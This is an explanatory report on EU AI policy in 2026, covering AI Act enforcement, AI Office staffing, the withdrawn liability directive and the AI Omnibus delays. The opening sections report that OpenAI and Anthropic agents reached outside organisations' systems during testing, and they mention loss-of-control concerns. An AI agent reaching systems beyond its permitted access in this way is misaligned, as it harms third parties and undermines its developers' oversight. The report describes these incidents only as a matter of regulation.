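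That autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), which had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

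### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

The answer may decide both cases. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI models before they reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. On the narrow reading, a company whose unreleased model breaks into someone's systems has not violated the Act, though it may have violated other laws.

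The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest phase of building a model. The Commission took the same position in its 2025 guidelines, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

Several parts of the Act support the Commission. Providers must assess systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. They must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be long before release. The Act also requires adversarial testing, and it would be odd to require such tests without requiring providers to run them safely.

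The Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market when a company uses it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has likewise argued that the Act can apply to models that a company deploys only internally.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion probably does not apply when an agent accidentally reaches a real company's computers from the laboratory. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose.

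The Commission has the stronger argument when a model is on the market or headed there, because the duty to assess risks from development would mean little if it began only at release. The exemption is much harder to overcome for an experimental model that the company never sells or puts to use. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. A company facing a large fine can argue that penalties need a clear legal basis. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the Act needed an update.

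The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine how the company managed its risks, without having to treat the escape itself as a breach. It has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an earlier testing incident, in May 2026.

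Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, withdrawing a model from sale has little effect if the provider isn't selling it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, for example cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

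### Staff and advisers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Only 38 worked in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU budget for 2027. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different count, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

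By either count, the safety team has about one person for each company that received a request in August. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety team would have 76 if it received all 38 new posts. The AI Omnibus has also given the Office more systems to supervise.

Outside experts make up for some of this. In June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents of loss of control and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, according to the Commission. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The panel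 can raise alerts and its members can help with evaluations, but they have other jobs and cannot replace permanent staff who follow the same companies from month to month.

### Dialogue or early action

The Commission prefers to start by talking to providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. An official promised Soares a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This is sensible for a small office, because the companies know far more about their models than it does and will admit less if they expect a fine for every admission.

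Researchers and civil society organisations worried that the dialogue would never end. In a letter shortly before August, they urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She did not want it to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet.

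The Commission moved faster than these critics had feared, sending formal questions to more than 30 companies within a month. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. By early December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings against a model provider. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, informal cooperation did not give the AI Office enough information, so it had to make formal requests. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

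Political backing has to come from von der Leyen, who has spoken strongly about advanced AI. In September 2023 she told Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, quoting a statement by leading researchers and company heads. In May 2025 she said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists asked her to retract this after the Commission disclosed that its sources included remarks by the heads of AI companies. Those were weak sources for an official forecast, although progress since then has been much closer to her date than to 2050.

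In September 2026 von der Leyen announced that she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Soares reported that a Commission spokesperson, when asked about Amodei's proposal, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. That was optimistic, because the question of testing was unsettled and the safety team was small.

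### The Digital Services Act

The Commission can also use an older law, the Digital Services Act, against AI products. The act covers online platforms and lets the Commission supervise services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and fine them up to 6 percent of turnover, twice the limit for AI models.

In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under this law into the social network X over the chatbot Grok. Manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material had appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The older law let the Commission act more than six months before the AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

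ChatGPT could come under the same supervision. OpenAI reported that the chatbot's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. The platform law deals with risks from services in public use, such as illegal content, so it does little about the risks of an unreleased model that a company is testing internally.

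## Why did the Commission delay and withdraw parts of its own programme?

The Commission kept to the timetable for general-purpose models. But in 2025 it withdrew a proposed companion law on liability, and that November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply.

### The abandoned liability law

The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but it does not compensate people harmed by the company's system. They have to sue, mostly under national law, and normally prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. This is hard when only the defendant can inspect the software.

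The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal of September 2022, would have made proof easier without changing what counts as fault. A job applicant who suspected that CV-sorting software had discriminated against her could have used it as follows:

1. She asks the provider or the employer for evidence about the system. If they refuse, she can ask a court to order disclosure, provided that she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court protects trade secrets and limits the order to what she needs.
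2. If the defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that it breached the duty in question.
3. Once she has shown a fault, such as unrepresentative training data, or the court has presumed one, the court also presumes that the fault influenced the ranking, as long as this is reasonably likely.
4. She still has to prove that the ranking caused her loss, and the defendant can rebut both presumptions.

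Cristina Frattone pointed out a large gap in the proposal in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Its preamble excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given advice. An employer could have argued that a recruiter made the final choice after seeing the AI's ranking of applicants. Frattone thought the courts could have closed the gap, because the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that a credit score can amount to a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

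On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It promised to consider another proposal or a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Virkkunen also argued the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. In 2022 the Commission had argued the opposite, that liability law would fragment without the directive. Both arguments have some merit. The directive would have given all 27 countries a shared minimum set of rules on evidence, but each country would have written its own version and could have gone further.

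The forecast of deadlock was plausible but early. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, governments had held only preliminary discussions in the Council, and Poland, which was chairing its meetings, wanted to continue. But Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted Parliament to reject it. Axel Voss, the lead negotiator, had only started work on the directive that month. Kroet (2025) reported that he called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake".

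Voss and Benifei then asked the Commission to revive the directive in its next digital package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. In July 2025 a study for Parliament recommended going further by making companies liable for harm from high-risk AI even without fault, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* explains. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October. Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its legal affairs committee rejected doing so in December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

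The revised Product Liability Directive will help some victims. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It now treats software, including AI, as a product, and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It covers personal injury, damage to private property and loss of data but, as Verfassungsblog notes, excludes purely financial loss, violations of personality rights such as privacy, and damage to commercial property. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale.

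A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software can therefore use the directive, but the rejected job applicant cannot. She has to rely on national law and on EU equality law, which eases the burden of proof in discrimination cases but gives her no general right to see the employer's evidence.

### Reasons given and reasons suspected

In the explanatory memorandum to its November 2025 proposal, the Commission justified postponing the high-risk rules by citing missing harmonised standards and guidance, and delays in naming national authorities and the outside bodies that assess products. The standards had been due in April 2025, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without the delay, providers would have had to interpret the requirements alone in summer 2026, in some countries without an authority to ask.

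The Commission was partly responsible for this. The AI Act allowed it to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies missed their deadline, and it had not done so.

The Commission had also changed its priorities. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, quotes the report's warning that "excessive regulatory and administrative burden" can hold EU companies back. In February 2025 the Commission made simplification a general goal. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covered the investment side of the same policy, including "AI factories", which give developers access to supercomputers. In the plan, the Commission also promised to apply the AI Act in a simple and innovation-friendly way.

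In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

Late standards cannot fully explain this reversal, because the deadline for them had already passed when the Commission refused in July. It may have hoped then that the standards would still arrive in time. Or the lobbying may have worked, perhaps with help from Draghi, who called in September for a pause in the high-risk rules. The 513 replies to that autumn's consultation were divided. According to Niestadt, several business representatives wanted a new timetable, NGOs and citizens opposed one, and small firms asked for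 guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

Many critics also suspect pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the same day the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the liability directive. The speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal, since a work programme takes longer than a day to prepare. Verfassungsblog describes American influence as possible but notes that the directive was in trouble before the summit. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

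The Commission's choice of what to postpone is evidence that American pressure was not the main cause. It left the rules on general-purpose models, which affect the large American developers most directly, on schedule. It chose to postpone the high-risk rules, which also burden thousands of European firms, including makers of machinery and medical devices, whose complaints influence national governments. American pressure may still have strengthened the general case for simplification, but no public evidence shows that it decided either measure.

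The practical reasons also do not explain everything in the proposal. The Commission estimated that its amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to Niestadt. About half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI (the "AI literacy" duty). That duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any standard. The new timetable would account for €68 million to €204 million.

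### What the Commission proposed and what it got

The amendments to the AI Act were part of the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the changes technical and wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested", though Parliament and Council soon identified some.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | AI Omnibus, July 2026 |
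|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) | Rules start six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support exist, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Companies' duty ends; the Commission and governments promote literacy instead | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any particular level |
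| Systems in high-risk areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for detecting bias | Allowed for all AI, with safeguards | Allowed for all AI, but only where strictly necessary |
| Labelling AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six extra months | Four extra months, until 2 December 2026 |
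| Machinery | Stays under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Moves to machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent requirements |
| Non-consensual sexual content | No new rule | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The main dispute over dates was about certainty. The Commission's plan tied the start of the rules to the availability of the necessary tools, with final limits of December 2027 and August 2028. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted to link the start to standards and guidance. But companies might then have had only six months' notice, and the date would have depended on the Commission's own judgement. CCIA preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Parliament and Council also chose fixed dates, adopting the Commission's final limits. The rules will therefore start then even if the standards are late again, as they would have under the Commission's plan.

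Negotiators missed their late April 2026 target for a deal because they disagreed about products already covered by other safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the original high-risk deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already spent money to meet that deadline.

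The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise a CV-sorting tool that OpenAI sold and had built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the same tool if a start-up built it on OpenAI's model. It makes exceptions for systems built on a company's own model in areas such as critical infrastructure, policing, banking and the courts.

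For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter and seal business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on uncooperative companies. The European Commission estimated that the extra work under its original proposal would require 53 posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff. The other 38 match the number it has requested in the 2027 budget, so the new posts would probably go largely to this work rather than to the small teams that supervise models.

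The Council and Parliament's committees both called for the ban on sexual content in March 2026, two months after the Commission had opened its investigation into Grok's manipulated images. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and all child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps made for this purpose and to general systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The rule for general systems matters most for chatbots, whose providers could otherwise say they never intended such use. A user breaks the ban only by producing the material on purpose.

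The Commission's planned changes to data protection law are in a separate proposal from the AI Omnibus, so the adoption of the Omnibus did not bring them into force, and Parliament and Council have to agree on them separately. The changes would let companies use ordinary personal data to develop and run AI, with safeguards and an unconditional right for people to opt out, according to MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Member states could still require consent.

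### Was the delay justified?

Defenders of the delay can point out that the high-risk requirements survived almost intact. A company that guesses what the law requires before the standards appear may have to redo its work, and start-ups can least afford that. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE called the longer timetable reasonable. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also supported waiting for the standards.

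Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". That exaggerates what Parliament and Council adopted, since they restored registration and part of the literacy duty, and added a ban. But a less noticed rule gives critics a strong argument. Systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply are exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Some software will lose its exemption because it is updated often, but the risk of losing it also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements.

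Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the AI Omnibus from the other side. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought Brussels time. She is right that the changes are mostly cosmetic for the core requirements, including those on data, documentation and human oversight. The relief for smaller companies, such as simpler documentation, also changes the paperwork more than the substance. Her description is less accurate for the AI Office's new powers and the move of machinery to another law.

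It is hard to judge whether the core requirements are too strict before anyone has had to meet them. The Commission has moved closer to its critics on costs, and Niestadt reports that its staff now accept that several of the 2021 estimates may have been too low. This was a reason to reassess the requirements before postponing them, but the Commission skipped the impact assessment that could have done so. The case for more time is convincing in itself, but the Commission has to use that time to get usable standards, and the new law sets no penalty if it fails.

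### The Brussels effect

The delay also weakens the AI Act as a model for other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for how EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies that need the European market follow EU rules everywhere if a separate European version would cost too much. Their home governments may then adopt similar rules, since these companies already comply.

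The rules on general-purpose models fit this mechanism well. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a risk assessment made for the AI Office also covers the model that Americans use. Most leading American developers signed the Code of Practice. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" systems, including some used in hiring and lending. This category closely resembles the EU's high-risk category, although that does not prove that Korea copied it.

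The mechanism is weaker for high-risk uses. Employment law differs from country to country, so a seller of recruitment software may need a separate European version anyway. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did with a new AI model in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that year but postponed it before it took effect. Governments that consider copying the EU's high-risk rules will have no enforcement to learn from until December 2027.

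International agreements are another way to spread rules. In September 2024 the Commission signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on behalf of the EU. The convention is binding but leaves countries considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. Von der Leyen's plan of September 2026 to discuss the pace of AI with leading developers is more ambitious, because a slowdown would affect research as well as products. It would also be harder to achieve, because the Commission can impose conditions on companies that sell in Europe but has no comparable power over laboratories in the United States or China that do not sell there.
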